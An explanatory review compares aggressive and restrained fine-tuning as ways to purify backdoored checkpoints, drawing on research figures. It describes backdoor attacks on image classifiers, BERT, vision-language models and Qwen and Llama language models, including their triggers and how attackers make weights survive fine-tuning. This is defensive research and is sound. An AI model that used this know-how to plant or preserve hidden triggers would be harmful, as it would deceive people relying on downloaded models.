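# Aggressive versus restrained fine-tuning for removing backdoors from pretrained models

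## Backdoors, suspect checkpoints and the two pieces of advice

A backdoor in a machine-learning model is a hidden behaviour that appears only when the input contains a particular pattern, the trigger. On every other input the model works normally, so ordinary testing does not reveal the backdoor. An attacker plants it during training and keeps the trigger secret.

Training a large network from scratch is expensive, so users commonly download a checkpoint, a saved set of model weights, and fine-tune it, meaning they train it further on a task of their own. Building on other people's models in this way exposes them to backdoors. Since most of these users fine-tune anyway, researchers have studied whether fine-tuning can also deal with a backdoor, but their advice conflicts. Some recommend fine-tuning hard, with a high learning rate, a new final layer and large changes to the model's internals.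 Others recommend fine-tuning gently, with a low learning rate, few passes over the data and few trainable parameters.

### Two backdoors

Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2017), in *BadNets*, planted a backdoor in a network that sorts American traffic signs into stop signs, speed-limit signs and warning signs. They copied stop-sign images, added a yellow square about the size of a Post-it note to each sign, labelled the copies as speed-limit signs and put them in the training set. The network then classified 90.3% of stop signs with the square as speed-limit signs. Its average accuracy on unaltered images was 89.3%, against 90.0% for a network trained on clean data, but its accuracy on speed-limit signs was 82.9%, down from 88.3%. A user with no clean version to compare against would have trouble noticing the difference. The researchers also stuck a real yellow Post-it on a stop sign near their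 office and photographed it, and the network labelled it a speed-limit sign with 95% confidence.

The same thing works in text. Kurita, Michel and Neubig (2020), in *Weight Poisoning Attacks on Pre-trained Models*, took BERT, a widely used language model, and altered its weights so that certain meaningless words would make any film review look positive. One test review complains about a lifeless film on "the most heinous man who ever lived". Inserting "cf" before "lifeless" raised the model's confidence that the review was positive from 0.10% to 100%. They chose rare words because common ones would set off the backdoor by accident and draw attention to it, and ordinary training would probably overwrite their effect.

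Researchers evaluate a backdoored model by its clean accuracy, which is its accuracy on inputs without the trigger, and its attack success rate (ASR), which is the share of triggered inputs on which it does what the attacker wants. Kurita and colleagues call their version of the ASR the label flip rate, and they count only inputs that did not already belong to the attacker's chosen class. Even a model with no backdoor has a label flip rate above zero because it makes ordinary mistakes. In their film-review experiment, the rate for such a model was 4.2%. A defence can do no more than bring the ASR down to about that level.

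The poisoning rate is the share of training examples that carry the trigger and the attacker's label. *Backdoor Attacks and Countermeasures in Natural Language Processing Models* (Cheng, Wu and colleagues, 2023) writes the attacker's objective as the sum of a loss on clean examples and a loss on poisoned ones, so that training fits the real task and the backdoor together. The poisoned share can be very small. *Towards Stable Backdoor Purification through Feature Shift Tuning* (Min, Qin and colleagues, 2023) tested rates from 20% down to 0.5% on CIFAR-10, a standard set of 50,000 small training images in ten classes. At 0.5%, or 250 images, an attack with a patch as the trigger reached an ASR of 100% at a clean accuracy of nearly 95%.

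### What fine-tuning does to a model

The lower layers of a classifier turn an input into features, a list of numbers that represents it internally. In an image network, the earliest layers respond to edges and patches of colour, and later layers combine these into more complex shapes. The final layer, called the head, turns the features into an answer. In *Fine-Tuning can Distort Pretrained Features and Underperform Out-of-Distribution*, Kumar, Raghunathan and colleagues (2022) write the model as *f*(*x*) = *v* · *g*(*x*), where *g* is all the layers below the head and *v* is the head's weights. When a new task has different classes from the old one, the user has to replace the head, usually with one that has random weights.

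Training proceeds in small corrections. The user shows the model a batch of examples, measures the error with a loss function *L*, and computes the gradient, the direction in which the loss rises fastest. The weights then move a short way in the opposite direction:

*w* ← *w* − *η*∇*L*(*w*)

The learning rate *η* controls the size of each training step. An epoch is one pass through the training set, so 50,000 images in batches of 256 make about 195 steps per epoch. Whether a learning rate counts as high depends on the model and on the optimiser, the rule that turns gradients into steps. Kurita and colleagues fine-tuned BERT at 0.00002 by default, while image researchers using plain gradient descent often treat 0.001 as small.

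There are several ways to use those steps. Linear probing trains only the head and freezes everything below it, while full fine-tuning updates every weight. Kumar and colleagues compared the two on ten image datasets, none of them involving backdoors. On familiar data, average accuracy was 85% with full fine-tuning and 83% with linear probing. On data of a different kind, it was 59% with full fine-tuning and 66% with linear probing.

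Their explanation for the loss is useful for thinking about triggers. They analysed a simplified two-layer linear network and showed that the gradient on the feature layer is zero in every direction the training inputs do not span. Fine-tuning therefore changes the features of inputs like the training data and leaves the rest unchanged, while the head adjusts to the new features. Clean tuning data contain no trigger. If the trigger lies outside the directions those data cover, its features in this simplified network stay as the attacker left them, and only a change in the head can alter the response. Kurita and colleagues exploited something similar in BERT, reasoning that the embedding of a word (the vector that represents it inside the model) would get a gradient close to zero if the word rarely occurs in the tuning data. Deep networks are not linear, and each weight affects many inputs,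 so this does not prove that fine-tuning must leave a backdoor intact, but it is a reason to expect that mild fine-tuning might.

A low-rank adapter, or LoRA, falls between the extremes. In *LoRA*, Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021) freeze each pretrained weight matrix *W*₀ and train only a small addition to it, so the layer uses *W*₀ + *BA*. The matrices *B* and *A* are long and thin, and their shared inner dimension *r* is the rank. For a square matrix with 12,288 rows, full fine-tuning adjusts about 151 million numbers, while an adapter of rank 4 adjusts about 98,000. *B* starts at zero, so training begins from exactly the downloaded model. Hu and colleagues found that a rank of one or two can be enough to adapt the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3. The drawback for removing a backdoor is that *W*₀ stays unchanged, and the adapter can only add something that may or may not cancel the unwanted behaviour.

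### The defender's position

In this literature, the "defender" is a user who wants to be safe and has one downloaded checkpoint and some data for a task. Sha, He and colleagues (2022), in *Fine-Tuning Is All You Need to Mitigate Backdoor Attacks*, assume that the defender can read and change all the weights and has a clean dataset and a limited computing budget. The defender does not know whether there is a trigger or what it is.

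Cheng and colleagues sort the possible responses into two families. The first looks for poisoned examples in the training data or for triggers in the inputs to a finished model. The second works on the model itself, either diagnosing whether it has a backdoor or purifying it, that is, changing the weights to disable any backdoor it may have while preserving normal performance. A defender without a detector must decide how to train without knowing whether there is a backdoor to remove.

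Defenders have trouble choosing fine-tuning settings because they can't measure the attack success rate (ASR) without the trigger, which leaves them only clean accuracy. Gu and colleagues point out that testing on clean validation data cannot catch the attack. It cannot confirm that purification worked either, because a model can score about the same on clean data whether or not it still has the backdoor. Researchers can measure the ASR because they planted the trigger themselves, but a defender who uses their published learning rate has to trust that it works on the suspect model.

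Purification can also harm a model that was never poisoned. Researchers can measure this harm with a matched clean control, a model without a backdoor that gets the same treatment. In Kurita and colleagues' film-review experiments, an unpoisoned BERT reached 92.9% clean accuracy under their default fine-tuning and 90.9% with a higher learning rate and smaller batches. A defender whose checkpoint had no backdoor would therefore lose two points of accuracy to the harsher treatment for no benefit.

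### Poisoned checkpoints and poisoned data

The term "backdoor attack" covers two threats, which differ in where the backdoor is when the defender starts training.

A poisoned checkpoint already contains the backdoor when the user downloads it, and the tuning data are clean. The attacker has published the model in a repository, perhaps as a copy of a well-known one. Sha and colleagues distinguish three cases. The user may download an encoder, which produces features but has no head for the user's task; a classifier built for another task, whose head the user replaces; or a finished classifier for the user's own task. In the last case, fine-tuning is an extra step done only to remove a backdoor.

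An attacker who expects the victim to fine-tune can prepare for it. Kurita and colleagues assume an attacker who does not know the victim's learning rate or optimiser, but has either the victim's dataset or a similar one from another domain. They look for weights whose backdoor still works after fine-tuning. To first order, one fine-tuning step changes the loss on triggered inputs by −*η*∇*L*<sub>P</sub> · ∇*L*<sub>FT</sub>, where *η* is the learning rate, *L*<sub>P</sub> is the loss for the backdoor and *L*<sub>FT</sub> is the loss for the victim's task. When the two gradients point against each other, the step weakens the backdoor, and a larger *η* weakens it more. They therefore penalise such opposition when training the poisoned weights. The calculation covers one small step and ignores terms that grow with the square of the learning rate, which matter when the rate is high.

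*Moderate-fitting as a Natural Backdoor Defender for Pre-trained Language Models*, by Zhu, Qin and colleagues, studies backdoors that come from poisoned training data. The attacker releases a dataset in which some examples contain a trigger and a false label, but does not control the training. The victim downloads the dataset and trains a clean pretrained language model on it, so any backdoor in the final model was learned during the victim's own training.

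The field's terms tend to blur the difference between a poisoned checkpoint and poisoned training data. Min and colleagues study what they call data-poisoning attacks, but the term refers to how the attacker made the model. Their defender never sees the poisoned images, and instead receives finished weights and tunes them on clean data. Similarly, the poisoning rate describes the attacker's training set when the defender receives a poisoned checkpoint, but the defender's own training set when that data is poisoned.

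### Fit hard or fit gently

Aggressive fine-tuning is further training meant to move the weights or features far from the starting checkpoint. Kurita and colleagues suggested in 2020 that a learning rate close to the point where training breaks down could be an effective countermeasure. Sha and colleagues developed this into "super-fine-tuning", which alternates between large and small learning rates because "large learning rates tend to make the model forget backdoor triggers" while small ones preserve normal performance. They also insist on updating the whole model, because most attacks on encoders assume that the user trains only the head. Min and colleagues found that ordinary fine-tuning fails when the attacker's poisoning rate was low, which they attribute to the features of triggered and clean inputs being entangled. Their method, Feature Shift Tuning, starts from a new random head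 and penalises it for resembling the old one, which forces the features to move.

Restrained fine-tuning limits further training so that the model fits the main task and little else. Zhu and colleagues observed that a pretrained language model trained on partly poisoned data first goes through what they call a moderate-fitting stage, in which it mainly learns the features of the real task, and then an overfitting stage, in which it also learns the trigger. They therefore advise keeping training inside the first stage by reducing the number of parameters that can effectively change, training for fewer epochs, or lowering the learning rate. They regard the last two as near substitutes, since many small steps change a model about as much as a few large ones.

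Both groups report large drops in ASR with a modest loss of clean accuracy, one by raising the learning rate and the other by lowering it. Sha and colleagues found that a low rate could leave a backdoor working after 100 epochs, while Zhu and colleagues found that lowering the rate kept a backdoor out. The two groups assume different threats, a backdoored checkpoint in the first case and a poisoned dataset in the second. Neither result settles which learning rate to use when both the checkpoint and the dataset come from strangers.

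## High learning rates and what they erase

Super-fine-tuning is ordinary fine-tuning of every layer with an unusual learning-rate schedule. Sha and colleagues borrowed the idea from work on super-convergence, which found that networks can learn very quickly when the learning rate rises and falls in a regular pattern. The method does not require deleting parts of the network or training a second model.

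### How super-fine-tuning works

In the first phase, which lasts about ten epochs, the defender repeatedly raises the learning rate linearly from a base of 0.0003 to a peak of 0.1, more than 300 times higher, and then drops it back. The steps near the peak are meant to remove the backdoor, and those near the base to protect clean accuracy. For the remaining epochs, the rate swings between the base and 0.001, which Sha and colleagues say reduces overfitting. They offer these reasons as an intuition and support them with experiments.

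For comparison, they also fine-tuned every layer conventionally, at the learning rate used in the original training, which was 0.0003 with the Adam optimiser for encoders and 0.001 with plain stochastic gradient descent for classifiers.

They tested classifiers against five attacks, which differ mainly in the trigger. BadNets uses a visible patch. Blended mixes a faint pattern into the whole image. LF hides its trigger in the image's low frequencies, WaNet bends the image slightly, and Inputaware generates a different trigger for each image. The poisoning rate was always 10%, so the results don't cover backdoors planted with far fewer poisoned images. Min and colleagues found ordinary fine-tuning unreliable at those lower rates.

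### Three kinds of downloaded model

The encoder's backdoor was the easiest to remove. It came from an attack called BadEncoder, which trains an encoder to give every triggered image nearly the same features as one image the attacker chose. Any head the user then trains on those features will tend to put all triggered images in one class. The researchers adapted an encoder pretrained on CIFAR-10 to STL-10, another set of photographs in ten classes. The ASR was 99.8% when they trained only the head, but it fell to 12.7% within one epoch when they trained the whole model.

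That drop came from conventional fine-tuning at 0.0003, without the super-fine-tuning schedule, so it supports updating the encoder but not using a high learning rate. Sha and colleagues say the defence requires nothing extra, since many users would tune the whole encoder anyway to improve accuracy. BadEncoder was also an unreliable attack. With an encoder pretrained on STL-10 and adapted to CIFAR-10, the ASR was only 0.2% even when the researchers trained only the head, so there was no backdoor to remove.

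Transfer to a new task was harder. The attacker planted the backdoor in a classifier for CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes, and the user replaced the final layer and fine-tuned the model on CIFAR-10 or on GTSRB, a set of traffic-sign photographs in 43 classes. The attacker's original target class no longer existed, so the researchers counted an attack as successful when triggered images ended up together in some class of the new task.

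Conventional fine-tuning worked in most of these tests but often removed the backdoor only partially. Against BadNets on CIFAR-10, it cut the ASR from 94.5% to 37.8% in the first epoch and to about 20% after 20 epochs, but the ASR was still 22.1% after 100. Super-fine-tuning reached 9.6% within three epochs, with clean accuracy of 93.6%, in about a seventh of the computing time. On the traffic signs, it cut the ASR of BadNets to 8.8% after one epoch.

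The high learning rate did not reduce accuracy in this setting. Under the Inputaware attack, clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 after 100 epochs was 93.7% with super-fine-tuning and 89.8% with conventional fine-tuning. This may be because the model still had a new task to learn, so large steps helped it learn the task as well as remove the backdoor.

The defender gets no such help when the model is already a classifier for the user's own task, because it already classifies the clean tuning data well. Sha and colleagues assume these data are the same images the attacker started from. Conventional fine-tuning mostly failed in this setting. Against Blended on CIFAR-10, it left the attack success rate at 97.8% after 100 epochs. Super-fine-tuning reduced the rate from 99.8% to about 8%, with clean accuracy of 93.7%. The researchers consider 8% consistent with the model's predictions on images without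 the trigger.

Super-fine-tuning was also effective against the other four attacks, although the reported figures are not always consistent. For BadNets on CIFAR-10, the paper gives the remaining ASR as 6.9% in one passage and 0.9% in another, both far below the initial 95.4%.

Six other defences did worse overall on the same finished classifiers. Anti-Backdoor Learning, which tries to isolate the poisoned examples during training and then unlearn them, left BadNets at 89.6%. Neural Cleanse, which reconstructs a possible trigger and trains the model to ignore it, was the only one of the six that worked against Blended on CIFAR-10, but it could not detect Inputaware, LF or WaNet. It was also slow, taking almost one GPU-hour to remove BadNets from a CIFAR-100 model, compared with 0.147 GPU-hours for super-fine-tuning.

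The researchers also worried that extra training on the original images might harm privacy by making the model memorise them. An outsider can exploit memorisation to work out whether a particular image was in the training set, which is called membership inference. On the BadNets model for CIFAR-10, the accuracy of such an attack fell from 61.8% before super-fine-tuning to 56.9% afterwards, compared with 50% for guessing. The researchers suspect that super-fine-tuning had made the model generalise better.

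### Choosing the peak without seeing the backdoor

To isolate the effect of the learning rate, Sha and colleagues dropped the schedule and fine-tuned trained classifiers at several constant rates. Over 100 epochs, the attack success rate stayed high at a learning rate of 0.0001 and declined gradually at 0.001. At 0.1, the backdoor disappeared within one epoch, but clean accuracy also fell. The schedule is meant to remove the backdoor as a rate of 0.1 does, but without the loss of clean accuracy.

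A constant rate of 0.001 is less dependable than this experiment suggests, since the researchers list the same rate for the conventional fine-tuning that left Blended at 97.8%. Whether a moderate rate is enough seems to depend on the attack, which the defender does not know.

The amount of clean data also matters. Super-fine-tuning still reduced Blended to 4.4% with 20% of the CIFAR-10 training set (10,000 images), but left it at 95.4% with 10% (5,000 images). Less data can also mean fewer large steps, since at a batch size of 256 an epoch has about 20 steps with 5,000 images and 195 with the full set.

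Raising the first learning-rate peak from 0.1 to 0.3 removed the backdoor in almost all the researchers' tests with 10% of the data. On CIFAR-100, it cut the ASR of Blended from 98.8% to 0.4%. The higher peak also reduced accuracy. On CIFAR-10, the clean accuracy of the Blended model was 91.9% with a peak of 0.1 and 88.1% with a peak of 0.3. The researchers recommend 0.1 for users with enough clean data and a higher peak for users with little.

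This advice is hard to apply without the trigger. A defender with 5,000 images who tried both peak learning rates on the Blended model would see 91.9% accuracy with the lower one and 88.1% with the higher, and would naturally keep the first model, in which the backdoor still worked 95.4% of the time. They would choose the safer, higher peak only if they already accepted that clean accuracy is a poor guide and were willing to lose nearly four points of it for a benefit they could not observe.

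### Larger changes where the backdoor is

A high learning rate makes every step larger, whether or not the step affects the backdoor. In *Enhancing Fine-Tuning Based Backdoor Defense with Sharpness-Aware Minimization*, Zhu, Wei and colleagues (2023), a different group from the one that proposed moderate fitting, tried to direct the change at the backdoor. They first asked why conventional fine-tuning does so little to remove backdoors.

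Their example was a CIFAR-10 classifier with a Blended backdoor, a clean accuracy of 93.44%, and an ASR of 97.71%. They fine-tuned it for 100 epochs on 2,500 clean images, 5% of the training set, and the ASR fell only to 82.22%. The size of each neuron's weights hardly changed across the 512 neurons of the last convolutional layer. The gradients were tiny, which they attribute to the model already fitting the clean images well. The gradients were also no larger for the neurons most involved in the backdoor, so training was no more likely to change them than the others. The researchers identified these neurons by comparing each neuron's response to images with and without the trigger, which a defender cannot do.

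They could find a substitute, however. Neurons strongly involved in the backdoor tended to have large weights, and a defender can see the weights. Their method, FT-SAM, therefore allows large weights to change more. It uses sharpness-aware minimisation, a training technique that looks for weights whose loss stays low even after a small disturbance. The objective is

min<sub>*w*</sub> max<sub>*ε*</sub> *L*(*w* + *ε*), subject to ‖*T*<sub>*w*</sub><sup>−1</sup>*ε*‖ ≤ *ρ*

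Here *L* is the loss on clean data, *ε* is a temporary change to the weights *w*, and *ρ* limits the size of *ε*. The diagonal matrix *T*<sub>*w*</sub> holds the absolute value of each weight. Dividing the change by these values lets a weight of 2 move twice as far as a weight of 1 for the same share of the limit.

Each training step has two parts. The defender first takes a batch of clean images and computes the gradient *g* = ∇*L*(*w*). To a first approximation, the disturbance that raises the loss most is

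*ε* = *ρ* *T*<sub>*w*</sub><sup>2</sup>*g* / ‖*T*<sub>*w*</sub>*g*‖

The defender then computes the gradient again at the disturbed weights and applies it to the original ones: *w* ← *w* − *η*∇*L*(*w* + *ε*). The disturbance worsens the model's fit to the clean images, so the second gradient need not be tiny. Zhu, Wei and colleagues found that this gradient was larger for neurons more closely tied to the backdoor, and that the largest weights shrank most during training.

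In their main experiments, they planted ten backdoors in CIFAR-10 classifiers, again at a poisoning rate of 10%, and gave the defender 2,500 clean images. The average ASR was 95.71% before treatment, 38.81% after conventional fine-tuning and 2.47% after FT-SAM. Both treatments used a constant learning rate of 0.01. Average clean accuracy rose from 91.24% to 92.10% with FT-SAM, but only because two models that had started at about 84.5% gained more than six points each. Other models lost a little accuracy. The LF model, for instance, went from 93.01% to 91.07%.

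The average for conventional fine-tuning also hides large differences between attacks. It reduced the attack success rate (ASR) to below 2% for WaNet and BadNets but left it at 93.89% for LF. More clean data did not reliably help. Against the Trojan attack, conventional fine-tuning left the ASR at 99.70% with 500 clean images, 35.50% with 2,500 and 99.61% with 5,000. FT-SAM kept it between 2.5% and 4.4% in all three cases.

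FT-SAM also needed much less data than super-fine-tuning. With 500 images, it reduced the success rate of the Blended attack on CIFAR-10 to 3.01% while keeping clean accuracy at 90.83%. This is reasonably comparable with super-fine-tuning's failure on 5,000 images, because both studies used the same network design, took their attacks from the same benchmark and poisoned 10% of the data. The comparison suggests that a defender with little clean data gains more from directing how the weights change than from making every step larger.

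FT-SAM lost more clean accuracy on Tiny ImageNet, a harder image dataset. It reduced the average ASR from 89.64% to 1.16%, but clean accuracy dropped from 56.35% to 52.18%. Conventional fine-tuning kept accuracy at 55.75% but left the ASR at 41.76%. The researchers set the limit *ρ* to 8 on Tiny ImageNet and 2 on CIFAR-10. They report that a wide range of values works, but that a small *ρ* may not completely remove the more complex backdoors. The defender therefore still has to choose *ρ* and has the same difficulty telling whether the setting was strong enough.

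### Erasing a backdoor or damaging the model

An ASR near zero after purification may mean that training broke the link between the trigger and the attacker's chosen response while the rest of the model kept working. It may also mean that training damaged the model so much that it no longer does anything reliably, including what the attacker wants. Clean accuracy reveals this damage in extreme cases, but does not show its cause.

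If a matched clean control loses accuracy, the treatment must be the cause. Researchers can also test the control on triggered inputs. If it performs well on them while the poisoned model fails, the backdoor caused the failure, rather than the trigger making the inputs confusing.

Riaño, Abad and colleagues (2026), in *When the World Lies*, used such controls to study world models. A world model is a learned simulator that turns an observation, such as a camera image, into an internal state and predicts how that state will change after an action. A separate controller uses these predictions to choose actions. The attacker publishes a poisoned world model, and the victim trains a new controller on it with clean data. When the trigger appears in the image, the controller takes the action the attacker chose.

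One task was to make a simulated figure walk, with a score for each episode. With the poisoned world model and no defence, the controller scored 961 without the trigger and 42 with it. Fine-tuning the world model on clean data at a learning rate of 0.0001 did not remove the backdoor, and the scores were then 952 and 17. A clean world model fine-tuned the same way gave 957 without the trigger and 955 with it, so neither the fine-tuning nor the trigger was harmful by itself.

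At a rate of 0.003, 30 times higher, the gap between the two scores closed, but the score without the trigger dropped to about 670, a loss of roughly 30% of the model's normal performance. At the same rate with only a small amount of clean data, performance collapsed almost completely in both the poisoned model and the clean control. The control had no backdoor, so its collapse was damage from the fine-tuning itself.

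The study also found that clean fine-tuning can weaken a backdoor without erasing it. In a second type of experiment, the controller planned its actions by searching through the world model's predictions, and the task was to reach a target with a simulated arm. Clean fine-tuning cut the share of triggered steps on which the arm closely followed the attacker's action from 95.0% to 39.2%, so the attacker lost precise control of the arm. But the attacker could still make the arm fail on demand, as the controller completed the task in only 8% of triggered episodes, compared with 81% of normal ones.

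Riaño and colleagues attribute this to the region of internal state space where the poisoned world model sends triggered observations. They argue that clean data do not reach this region, so training does not correct the predictions there. Similarly, in the simplified network that Kumar and colleagues analysed, fine-tuning leaves features unchanged in directions that the training data do not cover.

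Clean fine-tuning was more erratic in large vision-language models, which caption images and answer questions about them. In *Purifying Backdoored Large Vision-Language Models by Removing Hijacked Directions*, Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) planted six backdoors in two such models, LLaVA-1.5 and Qwen3-VL, by poisoning only the module that connects the image encoder to the language model. When the trigger appeared in an image, the model's output contained the phrase "you have been hacked lol".

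As one of several defences, they fine-tuned the poisoned module on 1,000 clean examples for two epochs, at a fixed rate of 0.0002. In LLaVA-1.5, this left the ASR above 83% for five of the six attacks on the captioning task, and caption quality improved. A user who looked only at the captions would have been pleased with the result. In Qwen3-VL, the same recipe had nearly the opposite effect on question answering:

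| Attack | ASR before (%) | ASR after (%) | Clean score before | Clean score after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadNet | 100.00 | 7.23 | 84.24 | 58.01 |
| Blended | 97.46 | 0.20 | 83.56 | 8.66 |
| WaNet | 96.78 | 0 | 84.86 | 36.65 |
| ISSBA | 99.80 | 0 | 83.07 | 64.97 |
| TrojVLM | 100.00 | 0 | 83.72 | 37.30 |
| VLOOD | 100.00 | 93.95 | 85.29 | 85.68 |

In all five cases where the ASR fell sharply, the model became much worse at answering ordinary questions. In the only case where it kept that ability, it also kept the backdoor. An ASR of 0.20% for Blended means little when the clean score is 8.66. The researchers count an attack as successful if the output contains the attacker's phrase, so a model that no longer gives sensible answers also scores close to zero. They suggest that the training overwrote what the model had learned rather than selectively removing the backdoor.

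Conventional fine-tuning occasionally removed a backdoor cleanly. On the captioning task, it reduced the WaNet backdoor in Qwen3-VL from 99.80% to 4.88% without changing caption quality. The learning rate was 0.0002, the same as in the failures, where it left backdoors intact in another model and ruined Qwen3-VL on a different task.

The same study shows that removal does not have to be this destructive. Yang and colleagues compared the attacker's change to the weights with the change produced by a few steps of clean training. Most of the main directions matched, but a few that did not were essential to the backdoor. Deleting the change along those directions reduced the Blended backdoor's success rate in Qwen3-VL to 0% on question answering, with a clean score of 86.00. In LLaVA-1.5, clean fine-tuning and the other existing defences left at least 93% of the strength of the change along those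 directions. However, the deletion method needs the weights from before the attacker's training, which a defender with a single downloaded checkpoint may not have.

When the defender knows the trigger, a low learning rate can be enough. In *Backdoor Unlearning Generalization*, Bouger, Lasnier and colleagues (2026) planted backdoors in language models from the Qwen3 and Llama 3 families. Each trigger was a sequence of three unusual words that caused a behavior such as switching to French, writing in capitals or saying that the model's name was Bob. To remove a backdoor, they trained the model for 20 steps at a learning rate of 0.00003 on ordinary text, inserting the trigger in 1% of the examples and keeping the normal continuation after it.

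This suppressed the chosen backdoor. The same training on text without triggers left the attack success rate (ASR) of every backdoor unchanged. Both runs used the same small learning rate and number of steps, so the difference came from the content of the examples.

Removing one backdoor sometimes removed others. In Llama 3.1 8B, unlearning the switch to German, or either of the two backdoors that control capitals, also suppressed the switch to French. Unlearning the sentence about Bob barely affected the switch to French, and the backdoors that produced a fixed sentence mostly survived the removal of other kinds. The effect on other backdoors increased with the share of examples that contained the trigger.

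Bouger and colleagues then compared how each removal changed the model's internal activations with the change produced by unlearning a given backdoor directly. The backdoor kept working when the two changes were far apart, but its ASR dropped abruptly once they were close enough. This supports the idea that a backdoor disappears when the model changes in a specific way, and that a high learning rate on clean data is a crude way to cause that change because it also changes much else.

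A defender who does not know the trigger could try to use this effect by planting their own backdoor and unlearning it, in the hope of also removing the attacker's. Bouger and colleagues propose this, but they acknowledge that all their triggers had the same three-word form. Part of the effect may come from the model learning to ignore strings of that form, so a trigger with a different form might not be affected.

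## Replacing the classifier head and shifting the features

The main results for super-fine-tuning and FT-SAM came from models trained on data in which attackers had poisoned 10% of the images. Min and colleagues varied that percentage and found that fine-tuning on clean data works well against heavily poisoned models and badly against lightly poisoned ones. They concluded that the defender has to change the features, by discarding the classifier head and training the layers below it to fit a new one.

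### Fewer poisoned images, a more durable backdoor

They trained ResNet-18, a common convolutional image classifier, on CIFAR-10 and planted one of four backdoors during training. Two of the attacks were BadNets and Blended. The third, SSBA, hides a slightly different invisible pattern in each image. The fourth, the label-consistent attack (LC), puts its trigger only on images that already belong to the attacker's target class, so every label in the poisoned data is correct. Because each class makes up a tenth of CIFAR-10, LC can poison at most 10% of the training data.

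The defender had 1,000 clean images, 2% of the training set. The researchers tried ordinary fine-tuning at learning rates of 0.01, 0.02 and 0.03, and linear probing, which trains only the head, at 0.3, 0.5 and 0.7. They concentrated on settings that kept clean accuracy at about 92%, because a useful defence has to leave the classifier working.

Linear probing and ordinary fine-tuning both worked when the attacker had poisoned at least 10% of the images (5% for LC). Probing brought the attack success rate (ASR) of all four backdoors below 5% and lowered clean accuracy by at most 2.5 points, doing better on both measures than fine-tuning the whole network. At lower poisoning rates both treatments failed. With 1% of the images poisoned, BadNets still had an ASR of 100% after probing and 99.8% after fine-tuning. Raising the learning rate helped a little against Blended, but clean accuracy then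 dropped further than the researchers would accept. SSBA at 0.5% was an apparent exception, but its ASR was only 50% before treatment. The pattern was the same in two deeper networks, ResNet-50 and DenseNet-161, and on the GTSRB traffic signs.

Success at high poisoning rates is less certain than this suggests, since ordinary fine-tuning left the Blended backdoor largely intact at a 10% poisoning rate in the FT-SAM study.

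A low poisoning rate weakens some defences but not others. In *SoK*, Abad, Krček and colleagues (2025) re-ran a range of defences on CIFAR-100 and averaged the results over several attacks and networks. NAD, which fine-tunes a copy of the model and uses it to teach the original, left an ASR of 32.0% when the attacker had poisoned 0.5% of the data and 20.5% at 5%, as Min and colleagues' results would predict. MetaSift, which tries to pick out a clean subset of the training data, did worse at the higher rate, leaving an ASR of 8.3% at 0.5% poisoning and 47.5% at 5%. These figures understate how hard the low-rate backdoors were to remove, because they were measured after the defence and an attack with few poisoned images often starts out weaker.

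### Triggered images among the target class

Min and colleagues explain their result by where triggered images end up in the model's features. ResNet-18 turns each image into 512 numbers, which the researchers plotted in two dimensions using t-SNE, a technique that tends to keep similar items close together. In a model with a Blended backdoor planted at a 10% poisoning rate, the triggered images formed their own cluster, apart from the clean images of the target class. At a 1% rate, they were mixed in with the clean target images, and the researchers call such features entangled.

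For example, suppose a model has two features, *x* and *y*. The clean images of the target class sit at (4, 0) and (4, 2), and those of another class sit at (0, 1) and (0, 3). The attacker's head chooses the target class whenever *x* + *y* is above 3.5, which classifies all four images correctly.

In the first example, triggered images of the other class sit at (0, 6), far from everything else. Their coordinates sum to 6, so the original head assigns them to the target class. The defender then retrains the head on clean images, which pushes it toward the boundary with the widest margin, *x* = 2. Triggered images have *x* = 0, so the retrained head classifies them correctly, even though the defender never saw a trigger.

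In the next model, triggered images sit at (4, 1), halfway between the two clean target images. A linear head computes a weighted sum of the features, so its score at the halfway point is the average of its scores at the two ends. Any head that classifies both clean target images correctly must therefore assign the triggered image to the target class too. Training the head alone can't fix this, so the layers that place the image at (4, 1) have to change.

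This also explains why BadEncoder survived linear probing but not the training of the whole model: its attacker entangles the features on purpose.

The maps are weak evidence because they show one attack at two poisoning rates, and t-SNE distorts distances. The researchers also don't derive why fewer poisoned images should lead to more entangled features. They next ran a better test, forcing the features to move and checking whether the backdoor went away.

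### Starting again with a new head

Min and colleagues reversed linear probing by freezing the head and training everything below it. This changed the features too little when they kept the attacker's head, because the layers below still had to produce features that worked with it. They therefore gave the model a new head with random weights. In FE-tuning (FE stands for feature extractor, meaning all the layers below the head), the new head stays frozen, so the model can classify images correctly only if training moves their features to fit it. In FT-init, the new head trains along with the rest of the model.

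| Method | Head at the start | Head during training | Layers below the head |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probing | The attacker's | Trained | Frozen |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | The attacker's | Trained | Trained |
| FE-tuning | New and random | Frozen | Trained |
| FT-init | New and random | Trained | Trained |
| Feature Shift Tuning | New and random | Trained, with a penalty for resembling the old head | Trained |

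The researchers compared the first four on the same four attacks, at poisoning rates of 1% and 0.5%. Averaged over the eight models, the results were:

| Method | Average ASR (%) | Average clean accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| No defence | 89.9 | 94.7 |
| Linear probing | 90.8 | 94.4 |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 74.4 | 92.6 |
| FT-init | 52.6 | 93.6 |
| FE-tuning | 15.1 | 91.8 |

ASR was about 76 points lower with FE-tuning than with linear probing, and about 22 points lower with FT-init than with ordinary fine-tuning. (The paper's text gives 77.7 and 35.6, which do not match its own results.) The maps of the features fit these results, with triggered images separated from the clean target images after FE-tuning but still mixed in with them after FT-init.

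This supports the explanation, since FE-tuning forces the features to move furthest and removed the most backdoors. FT-init probably does less because its trainable head can adapt to the existing features, so the layers below need to change less. But FE-tuning left the LC backdoor at 65.0% when the poisoning rate was 1%, and it lowered clean accuracy by almost three points. Its random head has no particular relation to the classes, so only the layers below can adapt to the task, and they have only 1,000 images to learn from.

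### Feature Shift Tuning

Feature Shift Tuning (FST) is meant to combine the feature movement of FE-tuning with the accuracy of FT-init. The defender trains a new head, with a penalty that discourages its weights from turning back toward those of the old one.

Write *v* for the weights of the new head, *v*<sub>old</sub> for those of the attacker's head, *θ* for the weights of all the layers below, and *L* for the ordinary classification loss on clean images. The objective is

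min<sub>*θ*, *v*</sub> *L*(*θ*, *v*) + *α*⟨*v*, *v*<sub>old</sub>⟩, subject to ‖*v*‖ = ‖*v*<sub>old</sub>‖

The term ⟨*v*, *v*<sub>old</sub>⟩ is the inner product of the two heads, the sum of each new weight times the old weight in the same position. It is large when the heads point the same way, zero when they are at right angles and negative when they oppose each other. The constant *α* sets the weight of this term relative to accuracy on the task.

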